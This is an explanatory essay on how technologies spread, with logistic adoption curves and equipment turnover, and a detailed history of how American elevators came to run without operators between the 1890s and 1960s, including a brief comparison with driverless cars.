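# How Fast Automation Spreads: Elevator Installations, Comparable Technologies and What They Suggest about AI at Work

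## What an adoption curve measures and why adoption takes time

Technology diffusion is the process by which a new machine or technique spreads among the firms and households that could use it. Economists and sociologists have studied hundreds of cases. Hall's (2004) survey of that work, *Innovation and Diffusion*, starts from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's observations that diffusion usually looks slow and that its speed varies widely from one invention to another. The share of American households with a clothes washer took more than forty years to rise from a quarter to three quarters, while the share with a video recorder took less than ten.

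Automatic control covers machinery that takes over decisions an attendant used to make, such as when to stop an elevator car, which two telephone lines to join or how far to feed a cutting tool. The passenger elevator is an instructive case because it could run without an operator in small buildings decades before it did so in office towers, and owners then changed over quickly in the 1950s. How long does it take for the automatic share of new units to rise from one in ten to nine in ten, and what determines that time? People now ask much the same thing about artificial intelligence at work, and in both cases the answer depends first on what one counts.

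### Four measures of one change

Suppose a hundred firms own ten machines each, and every year they scrap fifty of the thousand and buy fifty new ones. This year, forty-five of the new machines are automatic, so the *installation share*, the percentage of units installed or sold in a year that use the new technology, is 90%. But most of the older machines still need an operator. Only 250 of the thousand are automatic, so the *installed-base share*, the percentage of all units in service that use the new technology, is 25%.

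Eighty of the hundred firms own at least one automatic machine, so the *adopter share*, the percentage of firms that use the technology at all, is 80%. Those eighty firms run 800 machines, 250 of them automatic, so their *intensity of use* (how much of an adopter's work it does with the technology) is about 31%. Depending on the measure, 90%, 80%, 31% and 25% are all correct figures for this industry.

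When firms are of equal size, the adopter share times the intensity gives the installed-base share: 0.80 × 0.3125 = 0.25. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, split payment card use the same way, into the fraction of people who hold a card and the number of transactions per holder. They note that the traditional measure, the adopter share, gives a company where one worker uses the technology the same weight as a company where everybody does. Leaving out intensity can leave out a lot. By one estimate they cite, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries around 1910.

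Software often has no machine to count, so intensity has to mean a share of tasks or hours. Tankwa (2026) warns in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares are not interchangeable, and that a curve for one is a poor guide to the speed of another. This warning applies to both elevators and software.

### The logistic curve

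Most diffusion studies summarise an S-shaped path with the logistic curve, on which a share *s* grows in proportion both to the share already reached and to the share still to go:

ds/dt = b · s · (1 − s)

Growth is slow at first because few have the technology, and slow at the end because few are left without it. It peaks at one half. Solving the equation and taking logarithms turns the S into a straight line:

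ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + bt

Here *t* is time in years, *a* sets the curve's position in time and *b* sets how fast it rises. The odds that a unit is of the new kind are s/(1 − s), and on a logistic curve those odds rise by the same percentage every year.

At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and at 90% they are 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. The *10-to-90 time* is therefore ln(81)/b, or 4.39/b. Grübler, in *Time for a Change*, uses it as the standard measure of how long diffusion takes. The American canal network, for example, took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its full extent, so its b was about 0.14. Growth from a quarter to three quarters takes exactly half the 10-to-90 time, so if washers and video recorders followed logistic curves, the 10-to-90 time was more than eighty years for washers and less than twenty for video recorders.

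Two observations are enough to calculate b. In an invented example, automatic units make up 20% of new installations in one year and 60% five years later. The logarithms of the odds are ln(0.25) = −1.386 and ln(1.5) = 0.405. They rise by 1.792 in five years, so b = 0.358 and the 10-to-90 time is 4.39/0.358, or about 12.3 years. The curve passes 10% a little over two years before the first observation, 50% just under four years after it, and 90% ten years after it.

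This calculation is convenient, but two points cannot test whether the curve is right, because a logistic curve will pass through any two rising points. The calculation also assumes a ceiling of 100%. If specialised uses permanently keep the old equipment at a fifth of sales, both shares must be divided by 0.8 before calculating b, which is then 0.439. The curve then takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and the installation share never exceeds 80%. Electric motors reached a ceiling of this kind. They supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898 and levelled off near 90% around 1940, presumably, Hall writes, because some specialised uses favoured other motors.

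The logistic curve has a long record of fitting the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, but it does much worse on measures of how intensively a technology is used. In one test that Comin and Mestieri review, it failed to fit 53% of 3,921 technology-country pairs. About half of the failures involved technologies with a rising ceiling, such as cars, televisions and cash machines. The number of cars per head, for example, can keep climbing for a century. This is less of a problem for a study of installation shares, because a share of new units cannot exceed 100%.

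Newer evidence also points to a common shape. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) compares 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and finds that their S-curves are remarkably similar. A Bertalanffy-Richards curve, a relative of the logistic whose upper half need not mirror its lower half, describes them best. But a sample of mature technologies leaves out those still spreading, which can follow a different path. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* finds that wind and solar power went through an erratic early phase, then a brief acceleration that ended at roughly 3% of electricity generation. Growth was then steadier for a long stretch, with spurts and pauses, but slower overall than at the first peak.

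### Why equipment in service lags behind sales

Suppose that from today every new unit is automatic, and that owners replace a random 5% of a constant stock each year, spread evenly through the year. After *t* years, the share of old units still in service is e^(−0.05t). Half remain after about 14 years (ln(2)/0.05) and a tenth after about 46 (ln(10)/0.05). The average unit lasts 20 years, but because replacement is random, some last far longer.

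If every unit instead lasts exactly twenty years, and ages are spread evenly across the stock, one twentieth of the stock is due for replacement each year. Until year twenty, every unit replaced is of the old type, so half the stock is automatic after 10 years and 90% after 18. Average life and purchases are the same as before, but automatic units reach 90% of the stock 28 years sooner.

Buyers rarely switch all at once, so the lower rows of the table below use a logistic change instead of a sudden one. In those rows, the installation share takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90% and passes 50% in year zero.

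| New units | How old units leave | Half the stock automatic | 90% automatic | 10-to-90 time of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All automatic from year 0 | Random 5% a year | year 14 | year 46 | 44 years |
| All automatic from year 0 | Each lasts 20 years | year 10 | year 18 | 16 years |
| All automatic from year 0 | Random 5% a year, plus retrofits of 5% | year 7 | year 23 | 22 years |
| Gradual change over ten years | Random 5% a year | year 14 | year 46 | 45 years |
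| Gradual change over ten years | Each lasts 20 years | year 10 | year 19 | 18 years |

Whether buyers changed their minds in a day or over a decade makes almost no difference to how long the stock takes to change (44 years against 45, or 16 against 18). Service life has a much larger effect. Someone who has only a count of equipment in service can therefore learn a lot about how long the equipment lasts but only a little about how quickly buyers changed their minds.

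A *retrofit* converts a unit already in service before it wears out. If owners convert 5% of the remaining manual units each year on top of the 5% they scrap, manual units disappear at 10% a year and every waiting time halves, as in the table's third row. If the stock instead grows by 5% a year and all new units are automatic, the manual share also shrinks at 10% a year, without any retrofits.

The installation share counts only new units, so it excludes retrofits. Combining the two in one statistic would obscure how common each is. They also differ in cost. Suppose a manual unit costs $80,000, an automatic one $100,000 and a conversion $60,000, and that automatic running saves $10,000 a year in wages. An owner who needs a new unit anyway pays $20,000 extra for an automatic one and has a *payback period*, the years of savings needed to recover the extra cost, of two years. An owner who converts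 a working manual unit has a payback period of six years. Retrofits should therefore trail new installations in most cases, and a wave of them is a sign that the savings are large or that something is compelling owners to convert.

Real fleets behave more like the fixed-life case. Grübler finds that cars replaced horses in the United States with a 10-to-90 time of twelve years, and that catalytic converters spread through the American car fleet in the same time. He suggests this is probably because horses and cars both have working lives of ten to twelve years. With an average life of twelve years, a sudden switch in sales would take the fleet from 10% to 90% in just under ten years if every car lasted equally long, and in about 26 if owners scrapped cars at random. The converters' time is closer to the lower figure, as one would expect of machines that wear out with age. The horse figure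 is weaker evidence, because the number of cars was growing fast and that growth alone would raise their share.

### Explanations of the S shape

Equipment turnover explains why a technology's share of the existing stock lags its share of sales. It does not explain why the share of new installations rises slowly at first, since each buyer makes a new choice, so economists have looked for other explanations.

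According to Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion*, the most common model is the epidemic one, in which lack of information limits the pace of adoption. People learn about the technology, what it does and how to use it from those who already have it. The chance that a non-user meets a user is proportional to the share of users, *s*, and the share left to persuade is 1 − *s*, so adoption grows in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), which is the logistic equation. Hall explains that this produces an S-curve even if buyers have identical tastes and the price stays constant. If this model is right, firms in close contact with earlier users should adopt first, whatever their size, and publicity should speed adoption more than a price cut. In the Bass model, a variant popular in marketing, mass media are the main influence early on and conversation between people is the main influence later. In estimates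 for household durables, conversation has been much more important than mass media.

In the main rival account, firms may all know about the technology, but adopting it becomes worthwhile for some sooner than for others. Economists usually call this the probit model. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits Paul David with deriving S-shaped paths from such differences among adopters in a 1969 paper. Each firm has a threshold cost below which adoption is worthwhile. If most thresholds lie near the average and few at the extremes, a steadily falling cost will cross a few of them at first, then many, then a few again.

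Unlike the epidemic model, this model predicts that firms will adopt earlier if they pay higher wages, operate at a larger scale or have other reasons to value the machine more. A jump in wages should produce a prompt jump in adoption, because firms already know about the machine. If costs and benefits stop changing, adoption should stop spreading, even if most firms have not adopted. David's work on the mechanical reaper fits this pattern. American farmers waited until labour became expensive enough, and British farmers waited longer because the machine needed large fields and theirs were small and divided by hedgerows. Stokey (2021), in *Technology Diffusion*, also focuses on changes in the fixed cost of adopting. Larger firms only tend to adopt first, and small American steelmakers adopted the basic oxygen furnace before large ones did.

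A firm can also know about a technology, stand to gain from it and still rationally wait. According to Hall, the most important thing to notice about the decision is that the firm is choosing between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits arrive year by year, while much of the cost comes at the start and is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring savings worth either 180 or 40, with even odds. Buying today has an expected gain of 10. If a year's delay will reveal which figure is right, the firm can wait and buy only if the savings are worth 180. Its expected gain is then half of 80, or about 36 after discounting at 10%, so waiting is better even though buying today is also profitable on average.

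On this account, firms should adopt sooner where the outcome is more certain and where they can resell the machine if things go badly. Luque's study of American plants, which Hall describes, found both patterns for three advanced manufacturing technologies. Unlike the other two models, this one also implies that announcing a better version for next year should reduce purchases this year. Improvements in the old technology can also delay adoption of the new one. Rosenberg's standard example is the sailing ship, which became much more productive in the nineteenth century while steam was displacing it.

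When equipment is durable, its age can determine which firms adopt a new technology and when. A firm whose machines are all three years old will wait a long time to replace them, even if it knows about the new technology and pays high wages. Adoption should therefore come first in new buildings and where machines have worn out.

The last main explanation is *complementary change*, meaning the other changes in equipment, organisation or skills that a technology needs before it is worth adopting. Electric power took some forty years to spread through American factories. David attributes this to the need to redesign a building's layout and reassign the work, which meant that owners tended to install electric power when they built a new plant. For networked personal computers, Hall cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that adoption costs about ten times as much in full as the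 hardware alone. Rules may also have to change. Building codes delayed plastic plumbing pipe in many American localities long after it had become the cheaper choice. Where this explanation holds, early adopters who buy the machine and change nothing else should see disappointing results, and cutting the machine's price should do little to speed adoption. Grübler gives a case in which complementary change combines with replacement. Americans scrap nearly all their cars within two to three decades and could in principle replace the whole fleet with zero-emission vehicles in that time, but the fuel supply would take longer to build.

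All of these mechanisms can produce an S-shaped curve, and several can operate at once, so a good fit to a logistic curve is not evidence for any one of them. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2007) shows that the shape still carries some information. It compares contagion, where people adopt on contact with an adopter, with social influence, where they adopt once enough others have, and with social learning, where they adopt once the experience of others convinces them. Adoption speeds up in a different way under each. But the paper also cautions that the curve's shape is no substitute for good data on individual adopters. Data on who adopted, when, and what had just happened to their wages, their equipment or the rules they worked under are more informative.

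### When to start the clock

A logistic curve never reaches zero, however far back in time you extend it, so any "time to adopt" measured from the start of adoption depends on which point you choose as the start. The invented curve above takes about 13 years to climb from 0.1% to 10%, then another 12.3 to reach 90%. Measuring from 0.1% instead of 10% therefore about doubles the time to reach 90%, even though the curve is the same.

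The possible starting dates for an adoption curve can be decades apart. Diffusion researchers distinguish invention, the first demonstration that something works, from innovation, its first practical or commercial use. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction sixteen years before the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began generating commercial power. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations that found a typical gap of fifteen to forty years between the two stages. A technology can take even longer to reach a particular country. For 25 technologies across many countries, Comin and Mestieri estimate an average of 44 years from invention to adoption, with a range from 7 years for the internet to 121 for steam and motor ships.

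Factory electrification shows how much the choice of start date can change a measured diffusion time. The spread of electric motors was nearly complete by about 1940. That is 58 years after 1882, Comin and Mestieri's date for electricity, and 42 years after 1898, when Hall's series on motors begins. It is only about 30 years after the take-off, the point where a slow start turns into rapid growth, which Hall places at about 1910. The 1882 date is for electric power in general, not the factory motor, and mismatches like this make published diffusion times hard to compare.

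A more principled starting point would be the first version fit for the main market. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, propose finding it by assuming that rapid adoption should begin when the new technology performs as well as the one it replaces. They measured how much music and video a dollar could deliver over the internet and through the post, then compared the dates when the internet matched the post with the dates when online distribution took off. Both cases supported the idea, with considerable uncertainty about the dates. However, two cases from one industry are weak evidence for a general rule, and one number can't capture the performance of many machines. An elevator, for example, has to be safe, quick and acceptable to its passengers.

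The 10-to-90 time avoids the problem because adoption shares define both its start and its end. But it leaves out the *availability lag*, the time between a technology's first working use and the start of its rapid spread. These two intervals differ greatly for the operatorless elevator, which passengers run themselves with automatic stopping, levelling and doors. The change seems to have taken half a century if we count from the first push-button cars in small apartment houses, but it looks sudden if we count from when office buildings could buy a version able to handle their crowds.

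## How elevators came to run without operators: the engineering and documentary record

In an office building around 1900, an operator started the elevator, chose its direction and speed, stopped it level with the landing, and opened and closed the doors. The operator also decided which calls to answer, passed waiting people by when the car was full, and reassured nervous riders.

A large building needed an operator in each car and a supervisor, called the starter, to coordinate them. The architectural historian Lee Gray, in *Lift Traffic Analysis 1890-1960*, describes cars in the 1890s that left the ground floor every 30 to 45 seconds and ran to the top whether or not anyone wanted to go there. The starter directed the operators and kept the cars moving at regular intervals. An automatic system for such a building had to drive the cars and coordinate them, and engineers took more than sixty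 years from the first push-button patents to develop one.

### Push buttons

In 1886 John Clark, a Boston engineer, applied for a patent on a hydraulic elevator with two buttons in the car, one for up and one for down. The passenger had to keep pressing a button until the car arrived. Five years later Andrew Coyle of Washington gave every floor its own button, so that one push sent the car there and stopped it. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray's series for the trade magazine *Elevator World*, describes a switch under the floor of Coyle's car that disconnected the landing buttons whenever someone was aboard. This prevented people on other floors from diverting the car, but it also meant the car could serve only one person or party at a time.

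The manufacturer Otis turned push-button control into a commercial product. Its engineer John Ihlder designed a drum that turned in step with the car, driven by a chain from the motor. Contacts on the drum stopped the car at the chosen floor. The car slowed before its final stop and could not move while a door was open. Otis sold elevators of this generation from 1898. In its January 1902 brochure for private houses, Otis showed a small girl on tiptoe pressing a button and promised that a child could operate the car safely.

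That year a committee of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested one of these elevators and recommended its designers for a medal. According to Elevator World, the committee thought an elevator for unskilled riders was harder to design than one for a busy public building. Without an attendant to use judgement, the elevator had to cope with every combination of buttons and doors that its passengers might try.

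### Why a tower needed something else

To ride one of these cars, a passenger pressed a button on the landing, opened the shaft and car doors, stepped in, closed the doors and pressed a floor button. On arrival the passenger opened the doors, got out and closed them again. Gray notes that the car stopped accurately only at fairly low speeds, and that while one passenger was using it, it did not respond to anyone else's calls.

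A hypothetical example shows how much the second limit matters. Sixty people in a small apartment house each take four rides a day, spread over sixteen hours, which makes 15 rides an hour. If each ride occupies the car for a minute, the car is busy a quarter of the time, and a resident who finds it in use rarely waits long.

Engineers in the 1930s estimated that no more than a ninth of a building's population would usually need an elevator in the busiest five minutes. In an office building with 1,800 workers, that would be 200 people. A one-call car that takes a minute per ride makes five rides in that time, so the building would need 40 cars if each person rode alone, or 14 if three people going to the same floor shared every ride. A car that takes 15 people to several floors and returns in two and a half minutes carries 30 people in five minutes, so seven would be enough.

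Extra cars are expensive because each shaft takes up space on every floor it passes through. Office tenants grew impatient after about 30 seconds, according to Time's *Science* column. To keep waits short, the owners of the Empire State Building spent nearly $400,000 on additional elevators and gave up more than four acres of rentable space.

Elevators that ran without an operator were therefore available by 1900 for houses and small apartment buildings, but not for office towers.

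### Automatic cars with operators inside

For decades, engineers improved elevators in tall buildings that still had operators. The first improvement was in levelling, because a fast car under manual control often stopped several inches above or below the floor. Gray dates the solution, micro-levelling, to the early 1920s. As the car approached a landing, the main motor cut out and an auxiliary motor brought the car level with the floor.

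Signal control, which automated the choice of stops, came next. *The Evolution of Elevators*, a short history by the Otis engineer Nichols, dates it to 1924. In the version that an Otis team under David Lindquist submitted for patent in February 1925, the operator pressed a button for each floor that passengers requested, worked the doors and started the car. The machinery stopped the car at those floors and also for people waiting to travel in the same direction. Where several cars ran side by side, only one stopped for each call.

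The panel in the car still had controls for an operator to use in unusual situations. One switch halved the speed, another made a full car pass waiting passengers without stopping, and a third, behind glass, let the car run with its doors open in an emergency. Elevator World interprets these controls as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings.

By 1927 some operators did even less. A news report from that year in the newspaper archive Papers Past describes cars that levelled themselves and opened their own doors by compressed air. An electric "go" signal had made the starter a figurehead in many buildings and eliminated the job in others. Popular Science reported in 1931 that Otis had developed signal control for slow, operatorless cars in apartment houses and then adapted it to towers. If so, the small-building market was both an early adopter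 and a place where engineers developed a method they later applied to harder cases.

The elevator trade's terms can mislead modern readers. Otis used "signal control" and "collective control" more or less interchangeably in the 1920s, though only some of the cars it sold under those names had operators. An elevator described as "automatic" in an old advertisement may also have had an operator.

### Collective control and dual control

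In May 1925 Lindquist's team applied for a patent on a version with no operator. Under collective control, the elevator stored every call and picked up all the passengers going in its direction. When traffic was light, one car handled most of the calls, and others joined in as demand rose. The application described a group of elevators running without operators about 25 years before such groups were installed in office towers.

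Passengers still had to work the doors. In a busy building, one person slow to close a door would delay everyone waiting for that car. Power doors existed by the mid-1920s, but these elevators did not use them. Gray suggests that the power doors of the day may have seemed too crude to be safe without an operator, although nobody at the time gave that explanation. Owners seldom chose passenger-run collective control for busy buildings.

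Some busy buildings had another option, the "dual control" car, which had a switch to change it from manual to push-button control. An operator drove it during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and passengers ran it themselves in between, so the owner had to pay one operator only part-time.

This arrangement fits poorly with the theory that fear kept operators in their jobs. Nervous riders would have wanted company most in the quiet hours, when the car might otherwise be empty, but the operator was absent then. The operator added capacity at rush hour. The design is evidence of what manufacturers expected owners and riders to accept, but not of how many owners bought it.

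### Doors, full cars and group control

Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948. Doors that opened automatically were two decades old by then, so he presumably means doors that could also close without an operator. Closing is more dangerous than opening because a passenger may be standing in the way.

Manufacturers tried several safeguards. Some doors had a rubber edge that made them reverse on contact, and others used a light beam. In a Hong Kong advertisement, Otis (1960) described the electronic doors it had introduced in New York in 1950. These doors sensed a passenger within a zone reaching from the floor to shoulder height and reversed before touching anyone. They also began to close as soon as one person had passed through, which encouraged the next to hurry. The seconds saved at each stop add up when a car may stop ten times on the way up.

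An operator could also see when a car was full and skip the next call, but an automatic car would stop for people who could not get in. One solution was to weigh the load, but Charles Lerch, a Chicago elevator contractor, argued in a 1953 patent application that weight was a poor guide because passengers vary so much. He proposed a floor of sprung panels with a switch under each, so that the car would skip calls when feet covered most of the floor. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes this and several other inventions meant to replace an operator's judgement.

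The last task to be automated was the starter's, which was to change how a bank of elevators ran as traffic shifted during the day. In the morning the cars should return quickly to the lobby, and in the evening they should return to the upper floors. Group control made these changes automatically. Otis sold its system as Autotronic, and its rival Westinghouse sold one as Selectomatic. By 1960 a standard handbook listed six operating programs, including "up peak", "down peak", "balanced" and "night". Gray finds that the handbook still included duties for starters and operators.

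By 1950, Otis had been selling elevators without operators for half a century. Nichols writes that Otis installed the first operatorless elevator that year, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, but this makes sense only as a claim about large office buildings.

The dates below follow from these accounts. Several are approximate, because some mark patent applications and others products or installations.

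| Operator's or starter's task | Small building | Busy office building |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the chosen floor | 1898 | mid-1920s |
| Stopping level with the landing | 1898, at low speed | early 1920s |
| Collecting several passengers on one trip | mid-1920s | mid-1920s, with an operator |
| Opening the doors | passengers did it | mid-1920s |
| Closing the doors | passengers did it | about 1948–50 |
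| Skipping calls when full | rarely necessary | by the early 1950s |
| Coordinating several cars without a starter | rarely necessary | from about 1950, often with a starter on hand |

Not everyone in the trade agreed that the problem was solved. In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor who had spent decades installing elevators, applied for a patent that called operatorless cars "not practical" in office buildings with heavy traffic. He wanted to put a television camera in each car and have operators run them from a console on the ground floor. Shirley had reason to disparage the alternative to his own invention, but someone with his experience could hardly have written this if operatorless cars had been familiar in office towers.

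A few years later, another Otis employee, John Persohn, spent fifteen days in 1956 and 1957 timing four automatic elevators in use at the Prudential building in Houston. Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study* summarises his thesis. To calculate how long passengers would take to get out at the upper floors, engineers used a constant derived from cars with attendants. In fuller cars, the value Persohn measured was about a third of that. This compares one building with a planning figure, so it may overstate the gain, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that automatic cars were still too slow for office crowds.

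### What the safety codes required

The national safety code offers little evidence that regulation was another reason for the long delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first elevator safety code in 1921, and later editions became known as A17. Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3* shows that the first edition already allowed for "button-control" elevators, so its drafters clearly regarded cars without operators as legitimate. The code required electric contacts on the car gates of power passenger elevators, but it let a button-control car travel with its gate open if the car was empty.

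One New York rule gave builders a reason to automate. The city's 1911 building code limited elevators to 700 feet per minute because of what human operators could handle, but the architects of the Empire State Building wanted up to 1,200. ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021) recounts how the code committee and city officials campaigned for a higher limit on the grounds that automatic controls, rather than human reflexes, would stop the new cars. The city could not finish revising the code before the building opened in 1931. Otis installed cars capable of the higher speed but ran them at 700 feet per minute until the rule changed, and operators stayed in the cars for another three decades.

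Office elevators were running without operators before the A17.1 safety code had rules written for them. War interrupted work on the code's fifth edition, which was not published until 1955. Elevator World's *The A17.1 Centennial* attributes the slow drafting after the war to rapid changes in the industry, including the modern operatorless elevator. The new edition required passenger elevators to handle a 25% overload, since no operator would be there to prevent overcrowding. By 1971 the code also required cars without a designated operator to have an alarm bell and, in taller buildings, a means of two-way conversation.

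A17 was a model code, and cities could impose stricter rules. But Otis's Dallas installation came five years before the 1955 edition, so owners did not have to wait for that edition to buy elevators that ran without operators.

### Did the 1945 strike end the operator's job?

The popular account centres on the public's fear. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a 2015 radio report for NPR, Steve Henn says that driverless elevators existed in 1900, but people hated them and walked straight back out. In his account, a 1945 strike then paralysed New York, building owners demanded a change, and the industry tried to calm the public with a soothing recorded voice, a red stop button and advertisements showing children and grandmothers.

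Parts of this sequence are out of order. Otis's 1902 brochure already included a stop button and the girl pressing a button. The recorded voice arrived in 1954, nine years after the strike.

On 24 September 1945 some 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers walked out of New York's commercial buildings. Their union had voted 6,780 to 199 in May for a strike covering 5,000 loft and office buildings in Manhattan, according to Keller's (1945) *Trade Union Notes* column in the socialist newspaper *The Militant*. The dispute was over whether owners would accept contract terms recommended by a panel of the War Labor Board, the federal body that handled wartime labour disputes.

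The historian Joshua Freeman writes in *Working Class New York* that more than a million and a half people stayed at home or milled about in the streets. He says the economy lost an estimated $100 million and federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. Henn's report describes the whole $100 million as lost taxes. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides into a truce, and the arbitrator he appointed set terms that favoured the strikers.

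Automatic elevators would have solved only part of the problem that week, though an owner might well have concluded that operators were a liability. A quarter of a million members of the garment, hat and fur unions stayed out because they would not cross a picket line. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, attributes much of its power to this kind of solidarity. The strikers also included porters and maintenance workers, whom automatic elevators would not have replaced.

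Owners also had no proven product to switch to yet, even though a strike can increase demand for one. Otis's first operatorless office installation and its electronic doors were both five years away. New York's operators had also struck in 1920, and owners of tall buildings went on employing them for another thirty years.

Otis chose Dallas for its first installation. In 1953, elevator manufacturers told reporters that Chicago led the nation in fully automatic office elevators (Pessimists Archive, *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*, 1953). If the New York strike had set off the change, one would expect New York to have moved first. This evidence suggests that the strike was not the trigger but doesn't prove it, because the manufacturers gave no figures and Chicago owners could have decided to automate after reading about New York's troubles.

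The date of the strike makes its effect even harder to isolate. ASME describes elevator development as essentially frozen during the Second World War. After the war, postponed demand for new elevators and for modernising old ones raised Otis's orders to 42% above their previous peak in 1929, according to the company history *Otis Elevator Company*. Changes in the late 1940s that seem to result from the strike may therefore be due to the end of the war.

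Andrew Miller (2026), in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, rejects the strike account, which he had previously repeated. He counts twenty-five years between the first elevator that could run without an operator and the first office tower that used one, and attributes the end of that gap to a combination of four ordinary forces. His count fits the interval from Otis's 1925 patent application to the Dallas installation, but it leaves out the residential elevators of the 1890s. The strike probably gave some owners another reason to want automatic elevators, but there is no good evidence that it determined when they got them.

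### Reassuring the riders

The clearest evidence that people feared automatic elevators comes from the 1950s, when owners of office buildings were already buying them. In the summer of 1954 Westinghouse introduced a talking elevator, one of ten automatic cars in the National Distillers Building in New York. A recorded voice asked passengers to press a button for their floor and told them to let go of the door. If someone pressed the emergency stop, the voice explained how to release it. *Popular Science* reported that a passenger could also speak to an engineer through the loudspeaker. Otis announced its own version, Elevoice, the following June.

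A *New Yorker* writer who rode the Westinghouse car thought the public was still wary of automatic elevators. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes the magazine's forecast that operators would run most of the new automatic cars until owners decided that tenants had become "brave enough" to press the buttons themselves. A building could therefore count as automatic as soon as the elevators were installed, even if its owner kept paying operators until much later.

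This suggests that fear could delay the removal of operators after a suitable elevator had arrived, but it does not explain the decades before. The later delay may also have been short. By the time Persohn observed the riders in Houston, about four years after their building opened, they moved quickly and knew how the doors worked. But they were office workers who used the same elevators every day, and visitors may have taken longer to adjust.

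Some of the new devices addressed passengers' confusion more than their fear. The trade press described Elevoice as a way to help passengers through the change from attendants to automatic cars. Lerch invented a light that flashed "OUT" when people were about to leave a car, so that those waiting would stand aside. A building in San Antonio installed it in 1954. In 1952, a Philadelphia reporter asked elevator operators about Shirley's television system. They thought it would be many years before automatic elevators replaced them, and they were more bothered by riders who pressed "up" when they wanted to go down.

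Unions tried to persuade the public that operators were worth keeping. Martin Dwyer was president of the Chicago local, which represented 4,000 operators and starters. In 1953 he told tenants that automatic elevators would not lower their rents, and that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings.

That fear persisted after the elevators were no longer new. A news story reproduced in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) describes young women in New York who would not board an elevator until half a dozen people were inside. Some newer buildings had put cameras in their elevators for doormen to watch, although police figures showed no increase in crime. Despite the fear, the Empire State Building was about to begin converting its elevators to run without operators.

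### The comparison with driverless cars

Henn told the elevator story because Google was then developing a self-driving car, and Miller says that everyone who discusses automated vehicles eventually brings it up. The usual moral is that the technology will be ready long before the public is, so companies should work to ease the public's fear.

Elevators ran without operators in quiet buildings long before they could do so in crowded towers, and a driverless car that works on quiet suburban streets may likewise be far from ready for a city centre in the rain. The operators who stayed in automatic elevators were like the safety drivers who sit in self-driving cars during testing, since in each case a company pays for both the machine and the attendant.

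Elevator engineers could enclose the whole route in a shaft and keep the elevator from moving until every door was shut. Most of the remaining hazards were at the doorway, and these took the longest to solve. Self-driving cars have to use roads, which are not enclosed in this way, so the number of years elevators took to run without operators is a poor guide to how long cars will take to run without drivers.

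## Elevator counts: new installations, conversions and jobs

From 1950, owners of office buildings could buy elevators that ran without operators. No documented series gives these elevators' share of installations for each year of the 1950s, so it is hard to establish how quickly owners bought them.

### The share of new elevators

Two unconfirmed figures suggest a fast change. Automatic elevators supposedly made up 12.6% of new American installations in 1950 and more than 90% by 1959, but neither figure has a known source in trade journals, Otis's reports or government documents. If both are right and the share followed a logistic curve, its log odds rose from −1.937 in 1950 to 2.197 (for 90%) in 1959. That gives a growth rate b of 0.46 per year and a 10-to-90 time of 9.6 years.

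The estimate of 9.6 years is the longest time consistent with the two figures, because "more than 90%" gives only a minimum for 1959. A 1959 share of 95% would shorten it to 8.1 years, and 99% to 6.1. Two data points also can't show whether the share climbed steadily or barely moved until 1955 and then jumped.

It is also unclear which elevators the figures cover. In 1950 "automatic" could describe a push-button car in a private house, an office car whose operator only worked the doors, or a group of cars with no operators. Otis advertised an "Optional-Attendant" feature for apartment houses, much like dual control. For a study of wages and jobs, the most useful definition is a car that passengers can run themselves, whether or not the owner still employs an attendant.

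On that definition, 12.6% looks too low for all new passenger elevators, because push-button cars had been common in apartment houses, private homes and small office buildings for years before the Second World War, according to the company profile *Otis Elevator Company, Inc*. The figure looks too high for large office buildings alone, since Otis installed its first operatorless office elevators only that year. It might be right for commercial buildings of all sizes, but that is a guess.

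The evidence on large commercial buildings is vaguer but better documented. By 1956, according to the same profile, the owners of every major commercial building with Otis elevators wanted Autotronic group control. Some of them may have kept their attendants, because Otis introduced Autotronic in 1948, two years before the version that could run without attendants. Otis also supplied only part of the market, with 40% of new American business in 1952, an unusually low share for the company. Around 1950, Otis and Westinghouse together controlled about 85% of the market, according to Elevator World's *The National Association of Elevator Contractors 1950-1974*.

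In the mid-1950s a U.S. Congress subcommittee listed electronically controlled skyscraper elevators as an example of automation, alongside oil refining and coal mining. By 1960 new elevators that needed an operator were rare. In large commercial buildings, the share of new elevators that needed no operator seems to have risen from almost none in 1950 to nearly all at some point between 1956 and 1960. A 10-to-90 time of roughly four to nine years would fit this evidence.

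### Elevators in service in 1936

Counts of elevators in service show how far automation had already spread in smaller buildings. *Vertical Traffic* (Papers Past, 1936), a New Zealand newspaper's reprint of a New York Times article by Victor Bernstein, gives the number of elevators in each borough of New York City and, for three boroughs, the number "of the automatic type that require no operators".

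| Borough | Passenger elevators | Automatic elevators | Automatic share of passenger elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 950 | probably 800 | 84% |
| Bronx | 1,675 | about 1,000 | nearly 60% |
| Manhattan | 20,680 | 11,000 (doubtful) | 53%, if all were passenger cars |

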